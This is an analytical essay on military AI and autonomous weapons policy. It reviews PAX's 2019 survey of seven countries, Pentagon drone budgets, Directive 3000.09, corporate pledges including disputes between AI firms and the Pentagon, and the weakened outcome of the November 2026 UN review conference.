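Suppose that *T* is 3. If B tests, A gets 4 by testing and 3 by rushing, so it should test. If B rushes, A gets 0 by testing and 2 by rushing, so it should rush. Both states prefer that both test, but each may rush if it fears the other will. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B testing. A's expected payoff is 4*p* from testing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from rushing, so A should test if *p* is above two thirds. If each state can persuade the other that it will probably test, for example by letting the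 other inspect its test procedures, neither has a reason to rush.

Now suppose *T* is 5. A does better by rushing whatever B does, so B has no reason to believe A's promise. Verification can help if it exposes cheating early enough for B to rush too, which leaves both with 2. If B is testing and the chance of exposure is *q*, A's expected payoff from cheating is 5(1 − *q*) + 2*q*. This is less than the 4 A gets from honest testing when *q* is above one third.

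Which case is more realistic depends on the weapon. An unreliable weapon endangers the side using it, which keeps *T* low, and commanders generally want weapons they can trust. But *T* could be high where speed decides a battle. Work once asked how the United States should respond if a rival's machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Verification would also be hard, because users of a weapon like the Super aEgis II can change its autonomy setting after the inspectors leave.

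*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race for AI supremacy mathematically and finds that the time needed to reach supremacy is crucial to whether competitors neglect safety.

### Budgets and plans in 2025 and 2026

American spending plans have grown greatly since PAX's survey. In April 2026 the Pentagon requested 54.6 billion dollars for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which oversees drones and other unmanned systems. The group had received 225.9 million the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The whole defence request was 1.5 trillion dollars, a rise of 42%, far above Wallace's threshold. The requested increase for the group equals about 5% of the previous year's defence budget. If that increase were all new money for AI, Scharre's argument that AI spending is too small to matter would no longer hold.

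But the figure covers much more than AI. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates and expands" oversight of all unmanned efforts, including procurement, training and maintenance. Some of the increase is probably existing spending that has been reclassified, and the figure includes remotely piloted drones. In an undated interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at only about 1% of the defence budget and described an "adoption competition" won by the military that makes the best use of the technology.

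The Pentagon also didn't have most of the money, which depended on reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget bills, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) explains. In October, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion through reconciliation, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, but two months later officials were still setting deadlines to establish it, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

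Rivalry with China is only part of the motive. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists China first among the threats it cites for its spending plans, followed by Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Pentagon official who spoke to DefenseScoop (2026) pointed instead to Ukraine, which has learned to fight drones with drones cheaply and in large numbers.

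China publishes no figure for its spending on military AI. Its official defence budget rose by 7.2% in 2025, faster than Wallace's normal rate but below the level of an arms race, though many foreign analysts believe the real budget is larger. In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for faster development of unmanned and "intelligent" combat forces in its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that China and Russia had both said they would begin to automate their forces on a large scale between 2028 and 2030.

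US funding requests thus fit the pattern of an arms race, while China has matching ambitions but no known surge in spending. Wallace's definition requires spending to surge in both countries at once, so PAX's claim remains unproven under that definition.

The warning about haste has better support. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon described military AI as a race and said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend. PAX and Scharre both feared this reasoning, and Chinese planners who read it have less reason to expect American restraint. The strategy does not prove that any weapon went into service without proper tests.

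## Where did governments stand on a ban, and how did campaigners use the report?

In 2019, none of the seven governments backed the treaty PAX wanted. China came closest, favouring a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. Only the United States had an official policy on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Slijper and colleagues.

### What Directive 3000.09 allowed

The American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the original text, three kinds of weapon could go ahead without special approval:

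- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. If such a weapon is on an unmanned vehicle and loses contact with its operator, it must not select new ones.
- Autonomous weapons that a person supervises, if they defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks and don't select people as targets.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

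Two under secretaries of defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve any other weapon before development and again before it entered service. The deputy secretary could waive this review in an urgent case.

*State of AI* makes the policy sound stricter than it was. The directive never banned lethal autonomous weapons and only set out who had to approve them, so it is misleading to call the approval procedure a "loophole", as the report does. The report also says that the directive prohibits the "selecting of humans as targets", but those words only limit the exemption for supervised defensive weapons. The three officials could still approve a weapon that selected people as targets.

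PAX was right that the directive left "appropriate levels" undefined. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, promised there would "always be a man in the loop" for decisions over life and death. But a Pentagon spokesperson later advised against writing that the directive required a man in the loop, since the phrase doesn't appear in it. American officials have explained that human judgment can apply to how, when, where and why forces use a weapon, rather than to each target. A crew that launched a Harpy might meet that standard without choosing which radar it hits, the choice that matters in PAX's definition.

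The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. The new version keeps the phrase, still without a definition, and the senior review, with slightly different officials. It adds the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. It also adds an exemption from the review for supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels by attacking equipment. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive and approvals and waivers under it. The 2023 version was still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI referred to it in a contract with the Pentagon.

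### Seven positions, then and now

Governments that defined "fully autonomous weapons" as narrowly as the United Kingdom and France did could reject them while giving up little. Russia's definition, from March 2019, covered unmanned systems "other than ordnance" that operate without any operator involvement. Ordnance includes munitions, so Russia could argue that a loitering munition falls outside the definition no matter how it selects its targets.

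China's distinction between use and development also left a large gap. A country could lawfully build and stockpile the weapons, then deploy them at short notice in a war, and its rivals would have good reason to prepare for that. In 2022 China narrowed its proposal further, to a ban on weapons that few armies would want. To be banned, a weapon would have to be lethal, act without human control throughout, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately and be able to learn beyond what people expect.

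Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a binding treaty at the UN review conference of November 2026, according to *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026). The later positions of the other four countries in this table date from 2022 and 2023.

| Country | Position in 2018–2019 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | It was premature to negotiate any legal or political instrument. Autonomy could help forces obey the laws of war. | Opposed a binding treaty in 2026 |
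| China | Ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development | Ban only weapons that meet five conditions (2022) |
| Russia | Existing law was enough, and machines could make fewer errors than people. | Opposed a binding treaty in 2026 |
| United Kingdom | A ban "would not have any practical effect", but a human must direct lethal force. | Rejected weapons that attack without "context-appropriate" human involvement, but still relied on existing law (2022) |
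| France | A treaty was neither realistic nor desirable. France proposed a political declaration instead. | Ban weapons that operate completely outside human control, and regulate others (2022) |
| Israel | A ban on something "so speculative" would be imprudent. The weapons might reduce harm to civilians. | Opposed a binding treaty in 2026 |
| South Korea | Opposed regulation, but in 2015 was "wary" of weapons without meaningful human control | Joined the United States and the United Kingdom in proposing rules based on existing law (2023) |

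Israel's position was the oddest, because it called the matter speculative when it already had the Harpy in service. France has moved furthest, but its proposal would ban only weapons outside all human control, so most of the weapons in PAX's survey would probably be regulated instead.

*State of AI* gives a conflicting account of South Korea, stating that it made no statements at the 2018 expert meetings but raised concerns somewhere that year. The first claim is more doubtful, because press coverage of the August meeting named South Korea among five countries that opposed opening treaty negotiations, which suggests that it did take a position there.

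Slijper and colleagues also contradict their own evidence when they conclude that France was the only one of the seven countries to consider ethics in its national AI strategy. Their chapter on South Korea mentions that the country's 2016 strategy provided for establishing ethics for AI.

### What PAX asked for

Slijper and colleagues made three recommendations to states:

- Impose an immediate moratorium on developing, producing and using lethal autonomous weapons.
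- Work towards a binding instrument that guarantees meaningful human control and prohibits weapons that can select and attack targets autonomously.
- Develop confidence-building measures, so that states worry less about what others are developing.

They asked companies to commit themselves not to contribute to such weapons and to write internal rules to that effect.

The moratorium would have been the hardest to apply. PAX called the ban "pre-emptive", but the Harpy had been able to select its own targets for decades. Taken literally, the proposed ban would cover the Harpy and perhaps also automatic missile defences, which many navies consider essential. States would first have had to decide whether the moratorium covered such weapons. Confidence-building measures would have been easier to start, since states could exchange information about their testing without agreeing on a ban, but PAX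 did not propose any particular measure.

### From the report to the headlines

When PAX launched the survey, it warned that a "killer robots arms race is brewing". Its statement quoted the army's goal for the speed of ATLAS but left out the survey's point that a human would apparently make the final decision to attack.

The Future of Life Institute dropped more of the caveats in its country summaries, which it published on 9 May 2019 and drew entirely from the survey. The summaries made the material easier to use, but wrongly described ATLAS, an army project, as a branch of DARPA. They also repeated the claim about South Korea's concerns in 2018 but left out the sentence about the country's silence that year, so readers could not see that the two conflicted.

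Quartz went furthest beyond the survey's findings, writing that "Seven countries are known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons". Slijper and colleagues had reported only increasing autonomy, which can mean a drone that lands by itself, and were cautious in describing how much control people kept. Quartz also wrote that every country except the United States said it supported a ban, but the survey reported the opposite for most of them. The article quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's prediction that the United States would drop its "existing ban on full lethal autonomy", though Directive 3000.09 contained no such ban.

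The Dutch-language technology outlet Computable covered PAX's call for a ban in the week of the launch, and Stop Killer Robots added the survey to its online library with PAX's summary. These uses show that the survey supplied material for a campaign already under way, but not that it changed any government's policy. The survey cannot have caused the best-known refusals by companies and universities, because those came before April 2019.

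### Asking companies and universities directly

The next two reports came closer to exerting influence, because PAX wrote to companies and published a ranking. For *Don't Be Evil?* (August 2019), PAX assessed 50 technology firms in 12 countries on whether they developed relevant technology, worked on relevant military projects and had promised not to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons. According to Clingendael Spectator, seven firms showed "best practice", 22 were of "medium concern" and 21 were of "high concern". Amazon and Microsoft were in the last group, partly because they were bidding for the Pentagon's JEDI contract.

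One example shows why PAX wanted promises about uses rather than products. The Canadian firm AerialX made the DroneBullet, a small drone that recognises other drones and crashes into them. Few people would object to this use, but the drone's software compares what it detects with a library of approved targets, which somebody could replace. AerialX was also working on a version with a warhead.

In *Slippery Slope* (November 2019), Slijper used a similar method to rank 50 arms producers, rating four as best practice, 16 as medium concern and 30 as high concern. The high-concern group included Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon and Israel's three main arms firms. The ranking depended heavily on who replied to the survey. A firm could get the top grade by explaining how it kept people in control of its weapons, while a firm that made similar weapons but didn't reply got the bottom grade. The results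 therefore measure openness better than danger. The replies also varied in value. Singapore's ST Engineering said it complied with Singapore's laws and treaty obligations, which sets no limit where no law on autonomous weapons exists.

The report on universities, *Conflicted intelligence* (Beck, Beenes and Kayser, 2020), used examples from several countries, without a ranking, to show how academic work could contribute to autonomous weapons. It reported that the Pentagon was the third-largest sponsor of American academic research, and that a British defence laboratory had funded work on drones and autonomous systems at 14 universities. In China, Tsinghua University had received about 13 million euros for research on combat operations that combine people and machines. Beck and colleagues did not claim that any of this money paid for a lethal autonomous weapon, and they accepted that much military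 research is unobjectionable.

PAX planned to follow its report on universities with debates and other events in more than ten countries, and offered an action kit. It also asked scientists to sign the Future of Life Institute's pledge not to contribute to autonomous weapons.

### Who refused, and for how long?

The boycott of KAIST had the clearest result. The university's joint centre with Hanwha was meant to work on command systems, navigation for large undersea vehicles, aircraft training and object recognition. Slijper and colleagues report that KAIST promised not to develop killer robots, ended the collaboration and set up a subcommittee on the ethics of AI. The boycott worked because a research university needs its colleagues abroad. It did not stop Hanwha, which Slijper still listed in November 2019 as a maker of sentry robots and unmanned vehicles.

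In January 2019 Patrice Caine, the head of the French arms company Thales, said the company would never pursue "autonomous killing machines". He also announced an ethics charter with "red lines". His promise mattered more than a similar one from a firm that made no weapons, but its scope depended on what Thales counted as a killing machine.

Technology firms have since moved towards military work. Google told PAX in 2019 that it had carried out more than 100 reviews under its AI principles, but it later dropped the ban on weapons work from those principles. OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and later that year agreed to work with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

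In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued. Its objection to autonomous weapons was narrower than PAX's. The company's head, Dario Amodei, said that today's AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might prove critical for national defence. Better technology could remove that objection, but PAX would still object to a machine deciding who dies.

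OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the height of the dispute. It said its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", this limit depends on the same undefined phrase that PAX criticised in 2019.

### The review conference of November 2026

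In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The ICRC wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and rules for the rest. The CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, was the last big chance to meet that deadline or at least start formal negotiations.

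Most countries wanted to act on autonomous weapons. According to Stop Killer Robots, 163 states supported a resolution expressing concern about them in a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October. Supporting such a resolution commits a state to little, so the campaign's count from the middle of the conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is a better measure. In 2019, Quartz reported that 28 countries were calling for a full ban. Support has clearly grown, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a binding instrument could permit some autonomous weapons under certain rules.

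Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. A less ambitious proposal, to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, had majority support early in the week.

Løvold describes how delegates weakened that proposal. By Thursday evening, they had suggested "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate". On Friday, a new draft said the protocol would mainly specify and codify existing law. That night, the protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still provided for negotiations on "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both that phrase and "negotiate". By half past three, the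 draft contained neither term. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind.

The states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the conference president, Julien Thoni, said the work should establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states can regulate. The talks now have a more definite task than they did in 2019, but the agreement does not settle whether the instrument will be binding. Stop Killer Robots called the agreement "watered-down".

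Russia did the most to weaken the text, and Løvold writes that the United States also weakened it. Either country can use the consensus rule again when the states decide whether to adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. Løvold concludes that governments serious about legal rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. States have already negotiated treaties outside the CCW against anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). Of the seven countries in PAX's survey, only France and the United Kingdom joined those treaties.
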